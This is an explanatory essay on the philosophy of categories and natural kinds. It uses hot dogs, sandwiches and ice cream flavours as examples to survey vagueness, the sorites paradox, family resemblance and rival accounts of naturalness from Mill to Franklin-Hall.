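# Natural categories with disputed boundaries: sandwiches, ice cream flavours and human values

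## Categories, borderline cases and natural kinds

A category is a way of grouping things under one concept. People who call both Lassie and the neighbour's terrier "dogs", for example, put them in one category. Some categories seem to follow divisions that exist whether or not anybody draws them. Gold differed from lead in density and melting point long before there were chemists. Other categories look like products of habit or convenience. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what separates the two sorts. They also disagree about whether a category can reflect something in the world, rather than only a choice to group, if nobody can say where it stops or if people put its limits in different places.

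Two puzzles about food illustrate the question: whether a hot dog is a sandwich, and which ice cream flavours are tasty. Americans have argued online about the hot dog for more than a decade. The journalist Talia Lavin wrote to thirty academics for a ruling, and the answers she printed in *Notable Sandwiches #89* included yes, no, both, and a refusal to answer without a survey of English speakers. As for ice cream, liquorice delights some people and disgusts others, and a decent vanilla can lose its appeal when pistachio is also available.

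Neither answer matters much. Value concepts, whose application involves evaluating, such as "good", "harm" or "cruel", also have unclear and shifting boundaries, and disputes about them matter more. Jesse Sheidlower, a lexicographer who answered Lavin, made a similar comparison when he wrote that if "sandwich" is this hard to define, courts should not expect a dictionary to settle the meaning of "genocide".

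### The basic terms

The *extension* of a category is the set of things that fall under it, so the extension of "dog" is all dogs. The traditional view is that a definition determines the extension by listing properties that every member must have and that together are enough for membership. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, gives an example from a London court where he sat on a jury. To convict someone of receiving stolen goods, the jurors had to be sure that the accused possessed the property, that it was already stolen, and that the accused knew this. Psychologists call the idea that ordinary concepts work this way the classical theory of concepts.

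*Typicality* is how good an example of a category something is, as distinct from whether it belongs to the category at all. A penguin is fully a bird but a poor example of one. Sheidlower illustrates this with soup. A typical soup is hot and savoury and is served at the start of a meal, but vichyssoise is a cold soup, and some fruit soups are sweet and served at the end. If a lexicographer defines soup as "liquid food" to cover every case, the definition also includes martinis.

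A *borderline case* neither clearly belongs to a category nor clearly falls outside it. The entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the lift, or elevator, as an example of a borderline vehicle. People disagree about whether it is a vehicle, and the same person may answer differently on another day. More information may settle some hard cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry describes a boy whose mother cannot tell by looking whether he is obese, but she may be able to settle it by calculating his body mass index. Other cases stay borderline however much is known about them. A man 1.8 metres tall may be a borderline case of "tall" even for someone who has measured him to the millimetre.

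A *natural kind* is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world, not only our choice to group things. Water is the usual example. The entry on natural kinds in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives "round and green things" as a contrasting example. This group includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which share only their shape and colour. Accounts differ on what makes something a natural kind, and most treat it as a matter of degree. Many philosophers allow natural kinds of artefacts, such as canoes and hand axes, so the fact that people make sandwiches does not by itself rule out the sandwich.

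### Three troubles a boundary can have

A category's boundary is *vague* when membership depends on a scale and there is no identifiable point on it where membership stops. For example, two slices of bread with nothing between them are just bread, and with a thick layer of cheese they are a cheese sandwich, but nobody can name the gram of cheese that makes them a sandwich.

A boundary has *disputed criteria* when people disagree over which features decide membership, or over how much each feature counts. The hot dog is mainly a case of this, since people can agree on every fact about the bun and the sausage and still disagree about whether it is a sandwich. Matt Garley, a linguist who replied to Lavin, pointed out that a hot dog's structure easily meets Merriam-Webster's definition, which admits any split roll with a filling. He contrasted this with how people use the word. A friend who asked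 for a sandwich from the corner shop and, when pressed, said "a hot dog" would sound as if he had changed his order. Neil Badmington, a literary scholar, noted that sandwich shops seldom have hot dogs on the menu. Lavin's friend Paul Vankoughnett, a mathematician, argued from the sandwich's origins that the Earl of Sandwich wanted a lunch he could hold in one hand while he gambled, and that few foods fit that better than a hot dog.

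Agreeing to classify food by structure alone would not end the dispute. *A Hot Dog is Not a Sandwich*, by the blogger ldmoray (2025), describes the Cube Rule, an internet scheme that classifies a dish by picturing its starch as faces of a cube. A bun that isn't cut all the way through covers three faces, so under this rule a hot dog counts as a taco.

A category is *context-dependent* when what belongs to it depends on the judge, the occasion or the things compared. "Tasty" is an obvious example, since it is natural to answer "Is it tasty?" with "For whom?" Linguists disagree, though, about whether the word's meaning includes a hidden reference to a taster. What counts as a "sandwich" also varies slightly with context. The philosopher Ásta told Lavin that a hot dog is not a sandwich when the invitation is to English tea, but may be one when the choice is between bread with meat and a bowl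 of ramen.

Context-dependence, vagueness and questions of criteria are distinct problems because they need different solutions. Naming the taster, the day and the six flavours on offer resolves the context-dependence of "tasty", but the word is still vague because there is no exact amount of pleasure at which a flavour starts to count. The same is true of words like "tall". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that even "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" has borderline cases. Naming the taster also doesn't settle whether a grainy texture should count against a good flavour, which is a question of criteria.

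Both puzzles contain all three troubles, in different proportions. The puzzle about "tasty" is mostly about context, with some vagueness and a smaller dispute over criteria. The hot dog puzzle is mostly a dispute over criteria, with some context and a little vagueness. Vankoughnett found the vagueness when he proposed turning a non-sandwich into a sandwich by running a fingernail down the hinge of the bun, since it is unclear how far the fingernail must go. Many writers call all three troubles "vagueness". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does so, and one of its examples is "good" as applied to a sport, where it is open which qualities matter and how to add them up. This broad usage is harmless until somebody argues that a category is not natural because it is vague, when it matters a good deal which trouble they mean.

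Ambiguity is different from all three. "Bank" has two senses, the side of a river and the place that holds money, and a speaker can say which one she meant while still using the word in its ordinary way. A sentence can even use both, as in the philosopher David Lewis's example of Scrooge, who walked along the bank on his way to the bank. With a vague word like "child", a speaker can't make it literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it; a lawyer who wants that meaning has to announce it. Some theorists, including Lewis, regard vagueness as an extreme form of ambiguity, with a great many senses instead of two. Even on that view, the sharper readings of "tall", such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", are much closer in meaning than the two senses of "bank". People who argue about whether a hot dog is a sandwich are not using "sandwich" in senses as unrelated as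 those of "bank".

### Games and family resemblance

A well-known problem with the classical theory is that, for many everyday words, nobody has managed to list the defining properties. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) was "game", which covers board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games. Chess has a winner, but a child throwing a ball against a wall doesn't win anything. Patience needs no opponent, and poker depends on luck far more than chess does. Wittgenstein told his readers to look for a common feature rather than assume there must be one. He found "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing" (quoted in McGinn's *Family Resemblance*), which he compared to the way build, eye colour and gait recur among the members of a family without any one trait being shared by all of them.

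Suppose a category requires at least two of three features, A, B and C. One member has A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C. Any two of these members share a feature, but no feature belongs to all three. According to Hampton, people find such a rule hard to discover when they look for it as a rule, but do much better when they sort by overall similarity to a central example, or *prototype*. In the 1970s the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis applied that idea to everyday categories such as fruit, sport and furniture.

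The two-out-of-three category also has a sharp boundary. A category whose members share no common feature therefore need not have a vague boundary, even if "game" and "sandwich" do.

It is less clear what family resemblance implies about the world. *Philosophical Investigations 65ff* discusses an article by the philosopher Renford Bambrough, who saw family resemblance as a way between nominalism and realism. Nominalists say that games have nothing in common except that we call them games, and realists say that they must have something else in common. Bambrough thought both were wrong, because real similarities can hold a group together without a single shared property. This helps anyone who wants to defend the sandwich as a real category, but only to a limited extent, because similarities are easy to find. A dog and a table, for example, both have four legs. Wittgenstein did not say how much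 overlap, or what kind, a grouping needs to be more than a name, and McGinn complains that he introduced the idea rather casually.

### The sorites paradox

Vague boundaries produce a puzzle of their own, which tradition credits to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. He used a heap of grain (*soros* in Greek, hence "sorites"). A cheese sandwich does just as well:

1. Two slices of bread with 10,000 crumbs of cheese between them are a sandwich.
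2. If two slices with *n* crumbs between them are a sandwich, then so are two slices with *n* − 1 crumbs.
3. Therefore two slices of bread with no cheese between them are a sandwich.

Line 1 is plainly true. Line 2 seems true, because it is hard to believe that one crumb could matter. Applying line 2 ten thousand times gives line 3, which is false. The argument also works in the other direction, starting from bare bread and ending with the conclusion that no amount of cheese makes a sandwich.

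The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three conditions for a sorites: an ordered series along a dimension that decides whether a word applies, steps so small that they seem to make no difference, and a word that is true at one end of the series and false at the other. Changing the amount of cheese one crumb at a time meets all three. The choice between structure and tradition does not, because it doesn't involve moving along a single scale in tiny steps, so solving the paradox would leave most of the hot dog dispute unresolved.

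The obvious reply is to reject line 2, but in standard logic this means accepting that for some number *n*, *n* crumbs make a sandwich and *n* − 1 do not. Theories of vagueness treat this consequence differently. In *Vagueness*, Mahtani (2018) names three theories as among the most popular.

*Epistemicism* holds that there is a crumb whose removal turns a sandwich into something else, but that we cannot know which crumb it is. Timothy Williamson, who has developed the view furthest, holds that the cut-off depends on how all the speakers of the language are disposed to use the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. He adds that knowledge needs a margin for error, so we can know that *n* crumbs make a sandwich only if *n* − 1 crumbs would make one too, and this condition fails right at the cut-off. The theory preserves standard logic, but it requires a boundary that nobody can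 find, fixed by a rule that nobody could recognise, and even its supporters admit that this is hard to believe.

*Supervaluationism* starts from the many acceptable ways of making "sandwich" precise, called sharpenings. One sharpening might set the minimum at 200 crumbs, another at 201, and so on through the doubtful region. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Line 2 is then false, because on every sharpening it fails at some crumb. That crumb differs from one sharpening to the next, so on this theory it is true that some crumb marks the difference, but not true of any particular crumb that it does. Critics find this nearly as odd as a hidden boundary.

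In *degree theories*, truth comes in degrees between 0 and 1. Suppose that the truth of "this is a sandwich" falls evenly from 1 to 0 as the 10,000 crumbs disappear. On a standard rule, an "if … then" sentence falls short of full truth by however much less true its second half is than its first, so every step licensed by line 2 is true to degree 0.9999. This explains why line 2 is so tempting, and why using it ten thousand times leads to a falsehood, since the small shortfalls add up. The numbers are the weak point, because nothing obvious makes "this is a sandwich" true to degree 0.62 and not 0.63 in a given case. And on the usual rule that "A and B" is only as true as the less true of the two, a contradiction such as "this is a sandwich and it is not a sandwich" can be half true.

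All three theories concern how vague words work, and none by itself determines whether a category is natural. Both "round" and "green" are open to sorites arguments, so an epistemicist will give the category "round and green things" a hidden edge, a supervaluationist a range of sharpenings and a degree theorist a scale of numbers. Under each theory, the category is still an arbitrary collection of apples and tennis balls. A precise boundary doesn't make a category natural either. "Things that weigh between 173 and 174 grams" has about as exact a boundary as possible, but there is nothing to learn about its members as a group beyond their weight.

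Supervaluationists often also claim that vagueness belongs to language and not to the things language describes. Other philosophers reply that some objects and properties are themselves vague, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that debate as unfinished. If the supervaluationists are right, the unclear boundary of "dog" is a fact about the word, and whether dogs form a natural kind would still be an open question.

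## What makes a category natural

Philosophers have argued since the 1840s about what, if not vagueness, determines whether a category such as dogs is a natural kind. Most start from the observation that people can infer a good deal about an animal from learning that it is a dog, but almost nothing from learning that it was born on a Tuesday. They disagree about what explains this difference, and about how much of the explanation lies in the world rather than in the people who do the sorting.

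### Mill's white things

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill contrasted white things with what he called real Kinds. White things share only their whiteness and whatever is connected with it. A white roof, for instance, stays cooler in the sun than a black one because of its colour. Members of a real Kind share an indefinite number of properties that nobody could derive from one another. Mill's examples were animals, plants, sulphur and phosphorus. He wrote that "a hundred generations have not exhausted" what the members of each have in common (quoted in Koslicki 2008, *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*).

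This explains why there is a science of plants and no science of white things. But Mill's account relies on counting properties, and there is no obvious way to do that. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, points out that somebody listing what ducks share could write down a few items or enough details of feathers and physique to fill an almanac. Electrons are also a problem for Mill, because they are as good a candidate for a natural kind as any, yet physicists generally characterise them by just their mass, charge and spin.

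### Grue emeralds and black ravens

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman found a problem with the inferences themselves. A thing is *grue* if it is green and first observed before New Year's Day 2099, or if it is blue and not observed until then. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue. The evidence for "all emeralds are green" therefore has the same form as the evidence for "all emeralds are grue", although the second claim predicts that emeralds first observed from 2099 onwards will be blue. Everybody draws the first conclusion rather than the second, and Goodman asked what justifies that preference.

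Goodman argued that "grue" seems like a trick word, made from two real colours and a date, only to speakers who start with "green" and "blue". The reverse of grue is *bleen*, which means blue if first observed before 2099 and green if not. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before 2099, otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem like the trick word to them.

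Goodman called words like "green" *projectible*, because people can rightly extend them from observed cases to new ones. A category's *projectibility* is how far findings about some of its members hold for the others. Goodman did not think nature fixes which categories are projectible. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts him among the antirealists, who agree that some categories work better than others but deny that this is because they match natural kinds.

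In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) linked grue to a puzzle by Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf fits the second statement, so it ought to be evidence for the first, but collecting leaves seems an absurd way to study ravens. Quine answered both puzzles by arguing that a case supports a generalisation only if it is similar to the other cases in the right way. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds if one of the grue emeralds is green and the other is blue.

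This makes everything depend on similarity, which Quine found hard to define. He considered saying that *a* is more similar to *b* than to *c* if *a* shares more properties with *b*. The definition fails if every set of things counts as a property, because any two things then share endlessly many properties. Quine thought that natural selection had given people a sense of similarity that is good enough to start with, and that science then corrects it. For example, things of the same colour strike us as deeply alike, but in physical terms they are not. Zoologists can ask how recently two animals had a common ancestor instead of how alike they are. Quine expected a mature science to replace the general notion of a kind with specific notions like this one.

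His own standard for a kind was generous and admitted any set whose members share a natural property. Positively charged objects therefore qualify, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) raises the question of whether a uranium nucleus and a balloon rubbed on a jumper really belong to one kind. Positively charged objects reliably repel one another, but that generalisation seems to be about charge and not about a kind of thing. Goodman's stock example, "green", raises the same doubt, because it is projectible but nobody thinks that green things form a natural kind.

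Jade is the opposite case, a category that philosophers usually reject although it supports some inferences. The word covers two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite. A chemist who finds that one piece is a silicate of calcium and magnesium has learned about nephrite, but the next piece of jade may be jadeite, which has a different composition. Magnus replies that all jade is fairly hard, inedible and suitable for making stone tools, so a person can learn these properties from one piece and expect them in the next. If projectibility is the test, jade passes it only for some properties.

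### Essences

According to essentialists, every natural kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for membership. They usually mean an underlying property, such as chemical structure, which people may not know even after using the word for centuries. This explains the difference between gold and jade. Any two pieces of gold behave alike because both consist of atoms with 79 protons, while two pieces of jade may share no such underlying property.

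Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made essentialism popular again in the 1970s with imagined cases. Kripke argued that a metal could look exactly like gold and still not be gold, if its atomic number were not 79. He also argued that if gold's yellow colour turned out to be an optical illusion, people would conclude that they had been wrong about its colour, not that gold had never existed. Putnam described Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear, drinkable liquid in its rivers is made of a different molecule, which he called XYZ. He held that this liquid is not water, even though it looks and tastes the same.

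These arguments show at most that an underlying property is necessary for membership, not that it is sufficient. Kripke's claim that a tiger must be a mammal, for example, doesn't mean that every mammal is a tiger. Nathan Salmon has pointed out that the argument from samples of water to H2O also needs the premise that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure, and anyone who grants that premise has already accepted a good deal of essentialism. The arguments also rely on intuitions about cases. As Sarah-Jane Leslie has argued, these intuitions may come from a psychological tendency to assume that things have hidden natures, whether or not those natures exist.

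Biological species give essentialists the most trouble. No sequence of genes belongs to all and only the fruit flies called *Drosophila melanogaster*. Likeness is not enough either, because an animal that evolved on a distant planet and matched a cat in every internal detail would share no ancestors with cats. Brian Ellis, who thinks that essences explain the laws of nature and that there must be gaps between natural kinds, therefore denies that species are natural kinds. Other essentialists say that the essence of a species is a certain ancestry. That suits biologists who classify by descent, but others define a species as a group of interbreeding populations, and some definitions supply no essence at all.

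### Clusters of properties

Richard Boyd, with species in mind, proposed that many natural kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*, sets of properties that tend to occur together because of causal mechanisms. No single property has to be present in every member. The mechanisms only have to ensure that departures from the usual combination seldom last.

The beard worm *Riftia pachyptila*, which lives around hot vents on the ocean floor, has no digestive tract. It has an organ full of bacteria, which it supplies with hydrogen sulphide, and it lives on what they produce. Young worms inherit this arrangement from their parents. If a mutation leaves one of them unable to supply the sulphide, its bacteria die. Without a gut it cannot feed in any other way, so it dies without offspring and the mutation disappears with it. The rest of the population depends on the same vents, so any other worm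 with such a defect also dies without offspring. The missing gut, the bacteria and the supply of sulphide therefore occur together in each generation, and a biologist who finds one of them in a specimen can expect the others.

A harmless mutation can survive and spread, so the cluster can change over time and vary between members. Even an individual that departs from the cluster in a harmful way still belongs to the species. People over 2.5 metres tall are rare partly because the disorders that accompany such growth often cause early death, but they are still human.

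Boyd's account explains, without appealing to essences, why inferences about species succeed, and it accepts that the boundaries of such kinds are vague. It fits chemistry less well. The laws of physics don't allow an atom to have 79 and a half protons, and no mechanism pushes deviant gold atoms back towards 79. Carl Craver has raised a different worry, that people partly decide where one mechanism ends and the next begins. If so, Boyd's kinds may depend more on human choice than they appear to.

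Even some species are difficult cases. The male of the deep-sea anglerfish *Linophryne arborifera* is about a fifth of the female's size, and people long mistook such males for parasites on the females' bodies. Magnus concludes that one specimen supports few inferences about the species, and he accuses theorists since Mill of "similarity fetishism". Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, replies that the two sexes also share a common ancestry, which supports inferences about how closely the fish is related to others. They share some anatomy and a habitat as well. The reply seems right, though it relies on properties that nobody can see by looking at the fish.

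### Dropping the mechanism

Several philosophers have kept Boyd's clusters but loosened his demand for a mechanism. Muhammad Ali Khalidi requires only that the properties be causally connected, so the chemical elements qualify. In his account, scientists revise their categories until the members share properties that support new generalisations and explanations. He puts these purposes above practical ones, so he rejects the old category of fish that included whales, starfish and clams. Valero thinks Khalidi goes too far in saying that this category has no value for inference, since anyone who knows that a creature is a "fish" in the old sense can infer that it lives mostly in water and needs water to survive.

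Matthew Slater drops the causal requirement too. In his *stable property clusters*, some of the properties reliably indicate the rest, whatever the reason. He compares them to three friends, Peg, Ralph and Quinn, who like each other's company, so anyone who spots Peg at the shopping centre can expect to find the other two. Manolo Martínez answers with a version in which the three are in a tense love triangle. Spotting Peg no longer helps predict whether Ralph or Quinn is there, but spotting Peg with Ralph is good evidence that Quinn is not. He argues that some genes work like this, because their effects on a trait depend on which other genes are present. Such a group supports inferences even though no single member predicts another, and Slater's definition seems to exclude it.

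Valero drops the clusters as well and says that a category is natural to the degree that it is projectible. A category is more projectible the more generalisations it supports and the fewer exceptions they have. On this view, gold is more natural than tigers, tigers are more natural than pets, and pets are more natural than animals belonging to the emperor. Even "things heavier than my head" is natural to a tiny degree. Valero regards these degrees as an advantage because they allow comparisons that a simple division into natural and non-natural kinds would hide.

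Quayshawn Spencer offered element 117, now called tennessine, as a counterexample. Chemists had made only six atoms of it, none of which lasted a second, so they could hardly generalise from samples. Valero answers that being difficult to study doesn't make something less projectible. Tennessine's instability is itself a reliable generalisation, and models predict other properties, including a melting point between 350 and 550 °C. That answers the tennessine objection, but comparing categories in general is harder. Suppose one category supports three generalisations with almost no exceptions and another supports ten loose ones. Paul Griffiths, who favours degrees of naturalness, admits that neither may be clearly more natural, and Magnus adds that it can also matter which members are the exceptions. Valero can safely rank gold above round and green things, since gold supports more generalisations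 and they have fewer exceptions, but identifying naturalness with projectibility doesn't by itself produce a single scale.

### Many real classifications at once

John Dupré's *promiscuous realism* is the view that there are countless ways to sort things into kinds, that these often cut across one another, and that many of them are equally real. Gardeners call both callas and cannas lilies, although neither belongs to the genus *Lilium*. According to Dupré, the gardener's and the botanist's classifications both follow real similarities, and which one to use depends on what a person wants to know or do.

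His best evidence comes from within science. Biologists who define species by interbreeding draw different boundaries between species from those who define them by descent, and organisms that reproduce asexually can form a species only on the second definition. Ecologists group animals in another way, as predators and prey, and none of these scientists need be mistaken.

Fish are a harder case for Dupré. He counts both the old category of aquatic animals and the newer one of cold-blooded vertebrates with gills as natural. Valero objects that the change from the old category to the newer one looks like an improvement, and that we cannot express that by calling both simply natural. Anjan Chakravartty argues more broadly that recent realists admit so many kinds that their view becomes conventionalism, the position they meant to oppose.

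### Conventionalism and categorical bottlenecks

Conventionalists hold that scientists' purposes are one set of interests among many, and that no classification, whether a botanist's or a cook's, follows nature more closely than the others. Some hold a weaker view, leaving open whether real divisions exist and doubting only that science can find them. Some attribute this view to John Locke. The sociologist Steve Woolgar defended a much stronger view, that "there is no object beyond discourse" and that scientists construct their kinds, including chemical kinds.

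Interests influence scientific categories. Robin Hendry has suggested that if early chemists had cared more about the speed of reactions, they might have classified the elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number. But as Koslicki points out, conventionalists still have to explain why "copper" supports so many good predictions and "objects currently in my visual field" supports so few. Doctors once thought that childlessness caused hysteria, a disease of women with symptoms such as delusions, insomnia and shortness of breath. Abandoning that category corrected a factual error as well as changing a custom.

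Ian Hacking tested strong conventionalism with two categories that people undoubtedly constructed. Paediatricians in Denver introduced the modern idea of child abuse in 1961, and investigators found real cases of it. A British inquiry in the 1990s into reports of satanic ritual abuse found no evidence for any of the charges. We therefore can't tell from a category's history whether it has any real instances.

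A category can be natural even if its members depend on convention, because there may still be plenty to discover about them. Nobody would be married without laws and customs about marriage. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that in many societies married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. The conventions that define marriage don't specify these differences.

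In *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall (2014) looks for a position between realism and the cruder kinds of conventionalism. She argues against realists that if natural kinds are wholly independent of us, while our categories depend partly on our interests, the two would match only by remarkable luck. She also rejects the simple pragmatist view that natural kinds are whatever categories best serve our aims, because it would make three ceiling fans and a particular geranium a natural kind if people's only aim were to pick out those four objects.

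Her own proposal is that natural kinds are groupings that match the categories that serve both actual inquirers and "neighbouring agents" well. These agents are imaginary inquirers whose mental abilities and aims in seeking knowledge differ somewhat from ours. A category need not be the best possible one for each of them, as long as it serves most of them well. She calls such categories bottlenecks because many different purposes lead to them. Neurons are an example, because they contribute to so many abilities of so many animals that scientists studying quite different behaviour would all need the category. The constellations do not qualify, because navigators could have divided the stars in other ways that worked just as well.

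The bottleneck view makes kinds fairly independent of anyone's particular interests, but Franklin-Hall accepts that people still have to decide how different an inquirer can be and still count as a neighbour. She also grants that her standard rests on the value judgement that categories should remain useful to later generations whose questions will differ from ours.

### Five categories compared

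Few of these philosophers discussed all five categories in the table below, so many of the entries apply an account to a case that its holder did not consider. "Round and green things" rates poorly as a natural category on almost every account. Essentialists exclude it even though being round and green is necessary and sufficient for membership, because they also require the condition to pick out an underlying nature. The accounts differ most on jade and married people, which support some inferences but lack a single underlying structure.

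| Account | Gold | Jade | A biological species | Married people | Round and green things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countless shared properties (Mill) | Yes | Doubtful: most properties belong to one mineral or the other | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Similarity (Quine) | Yes | Yes, on his generous standard | Yes | Unclear | A weak candidate |
| Essentialism | Yes: atomic number 79 | No: two minerals | No for Ellis; yes if ancestry can be an essence | No: law and custom set the condition | No |
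| Homeostatic clusters (Boyd) | Only if laws of nature can replace a mechanism | No shared mechanism | Yes: the model case | Possibly, if social mechanisms count | No |
| Causally linked properties (Khalidi) | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Stable clusters (Slater) | Yes | Weakly | Yes | In some societies | No |
| Projectibility alone (Valero) | Very high degree | Fairly low degree | High degree | Middling degree, varying by society | Close to zero |
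| Promiscuous realism (Dupré) | Yes | Yes, for some purposes | Yes, in several cross-cutting ways | Yes, for some purposes | No clear purpose served |
| Categorical bottlenecks (Franklin-Hall) | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Depends on who counts as a neighbour | No |
| Strong conventionalism | Not independently of us | Not independently of us | Not independently of us | Not independently of us | Not independently of us |
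| **Where they disagree** | Conventionalists dissent; Boyd's account fits poorly | Widely | Mainly over essences | Widely | Hardly at all |

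## The argument that natural kinds need sharp boundaries

Brian Ellis's reason for denying that species are natural kinds is partly an argument about boundaries. If it works, it also disqualifies the sandwich and most other everyday categories, whatever their members have in common. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some categories shade into one another smoothly.
2. When people draw a line across a smooth transition, the line is theirs and not nature's.
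3. A category is not natural if its line is one that people draw.
4. So categories that shade into one another smoothly are not natural.

"Nature draws a line" is a figure of speech meaning that the things on either side differ in a way that doesn't depend on how anyone sorts them.

### Locke's chasms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes an early version of this argument to John Locke. On its reading, Locke thought that genuine species would have "chasms" between them, saw only gradations, and concluded that the species we name are conventional. But Locke (1690) was discussing angels when he wrote, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, that "in all the visible corporeal world, we see no chasms or gaps". He argued that since creatures descend from us by easy steps, there are probably many species of spirit rising above us by steps just as easy. His evidence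 of gradation among creatures included flying fish, porpoises with "the warm blood and entrails of a hog", and water birds that tasted so much like fish that scrupulous Christians could eat them on fish days.

These examples are weaker than they look, because resembling two groups doesn't make an animal a borderline member of either. A porpoise is shaped like a fish and has insides like a hog's, but it is as much a mammal as a hog is. Evolution, which Locke knew nothing about, provides much better evidence of smooth transitions.

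When Locke argued directly that people make the boundaries of species, he relied more on disagreement. He expected people to give different answers if asked whether an oddly shaped newborn was human. He thought this could not happen if they had all copied their idea of the species from precise boundaries in nature. The *Essay* also tells the story of an abbot of Saint Martin who looked so strange at birth that people debated whether to baptise him. They eventually baptised him and provisionally declared him a man.

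This second argument concerns disputed criteria more than vagueness, and it proves less. People can disagree about a sharp boundary, as two prospectors do when they argue over whether a yellow nugget is gold or pyrite. Locke thought nobody could sort things by their inner constitution because nobody knew what it was. He mentioned chemists who failed to find the same qualities in different samples of sulphur or antimony. Chemists can now settle such cases by identifying the elements in a sample.

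### Ellis's categorical distinctness

Ellis takes chemistry as his model. The University of St Andrews' *Ellis The philosophy of nature Handout 2* (2016) lists five features he finds in chemical kinds. The differences between the kinds are real and don't depend on anyone's point of view, these differences are internal to the substances, the kinds form hierarchies, and they have essential properties. The fifth feature is *categorical distinctness*, which means that no kind passes gradually into another.

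The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with chlorine and argon, which are neighbours in the periodic table. A chlorine nucleus has 17 protons and an argon nucleus has 18. No nucleus can have a number in between, so chemists don't have to decide where to draw the boundary between the two elements.

Categorical distinctness rules out an atom that is a borderline case of chlorine, but it allows members of a kind to differ and a thing to move from one kind to another. Chlorine atoms, for example, can have different numbers of neutrons. In the radioactive isotope chlorine-36, a neutron can emit an electron and become a proton, which turns the chlorine into argon, but the nucleus never has seventeen and a half protons.

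In a passage quoted by Magnus, Ellis argues that natural kinds need sharp boundaries because they must exist independently of our conventions. If one kind merged gradually into another, we would have to draw the line between them, and then "it becomes our distinction, not nature's". T. E. Wilkerson similarly argued that if kinds lie along a continuum, they cannot each have a real essence.

A continuum alone doesn't create borderline cases, though. Ellis (1998), in *An Essentialist Perspective on the Problem of Induction*, treats physical quantities such as mass as natural kinds of property, and their precise values as the most specific species of those kinds. There are infinitely many masses between 2 grams and 3 grams, so these species have no gaps between them. But each value is exact, so a mass of 2.5 grams is not a borderline case of a mass of 2 grams. Ellis's objection must therefore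 be to categories where nothing settles what belongs in them, not to categories that are merely very similar to others.

### Lines across a smooth transition

Some continuous scales do have natural boundaries. As a basin of water cools, its temperature falls smoothly, but at 0 °C the water abruptly begins to freeze. Magnus similarly points out that the real numbers form a continuum, yet the whole numbers are mathematically important places on it.

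Ellis could reply that water does not change smoothly in his sense, because its properties change abruptly. That seems right, but it means that a continuous scale of temperature, size or weight is not enough to establish the second premise. We also have to check whether anything else changes abruptly along the scale.

Locke imagined an Englishman brought up in Jamaica who had never heard of ice, and who came to England and found the water in his basin frozen one winter morning. Locke thought that if the man called it "hardened water", it would not be a new species to him. He concluded that our distinct species are only distinct ideas with names attached, but the temperature at which water freezes does not depend on what anyone calls it.

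Epistemicists object to the argument for another reason. They believe that every vague word has a hidden cut-off, which would mean that even "sandwich" has a sharp boundary.

This would not help Ellis, because on Williamson's version usage fixes the cut-off. If English speakers had applied "sandwich" slightly more widely, the cut-off would have been slightly lower. People would then have drawn the line without knowing it, and their not knowing where it is doesn't make it more natural. By contrast, if speakers were a little stricter or looser in what they call gold, the word "gold" would still refer to atoms with 79 protons, because there are no atoms with 78.9 protons for it to include instead. Ellis needs boundaries that stay in the same place when usage shifts slightly, and epistemicism doesn't provide them for words like "sandwich".

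### Two hills and a valley

A category can be natural even if people decide where its boundary lies. Suppose two hills have a valley between them. A walker going from one summit to the other never reaches a point where the first hill plainly stops. A surveyor who has to mark a boundary might follow the stream or a field wall, and the choice would be partly hers. But the hills were there before she chose, and other surveyors would also find two summits and put their boundaries somewhere in the same valley.

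If a farmer divides a long, even slope into an upper and a lower pasture, however, he chooses both where the line goes and how many parts there are. The third premise is plausible for the pastures but not for the hills. A smooth transition shows that people have some choice about where one category ends, but not that they chose how many categories there are.

Magnus reaches the same verdict by restating Ellis's argument as a *reductio*. Suppose that some natural kind, V, has no sharp boundary. People use the word "V" to divide everything into Vs and non-Vs. In doubtful cases, only their decision about the word determines which side something falls on, so the division depends on people and V is not natural, which contradicts the assumption. Magnus replies that the contradiction arises only because the word is more precise than the kind. Speakers could leave the word vague wherever the kind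 is vague, and then nobody would have drawn a line. Scientists can work with such a word as long as there are clear members and clear non-members. Borderline cases cause them trouble only when they want to study those cases.

Richard Boyd went further and argued that a precise definition would misdescribe some kinds. In a 1989 paper that Magnus quotes, he wrote that scientific realists should expect terms for complex phenomena to have indeterminate extensions. He thought the right way to describe a borderline case is to say in detail how it is like and unlike typical members, and he contrasted this approach with "artificial precision".

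Suppose a biologist counts two populations as separate species once fewer than 1 per cent of births come from crosses between them. The definition is exact, but two populations with a rate of 0.9 per cent are in almost the same situation as two with a rate of 1.1 per cent. Nothing changes abruptly at 1 per cent, so a vaguer description would be more accurate than one that implies a real division there.

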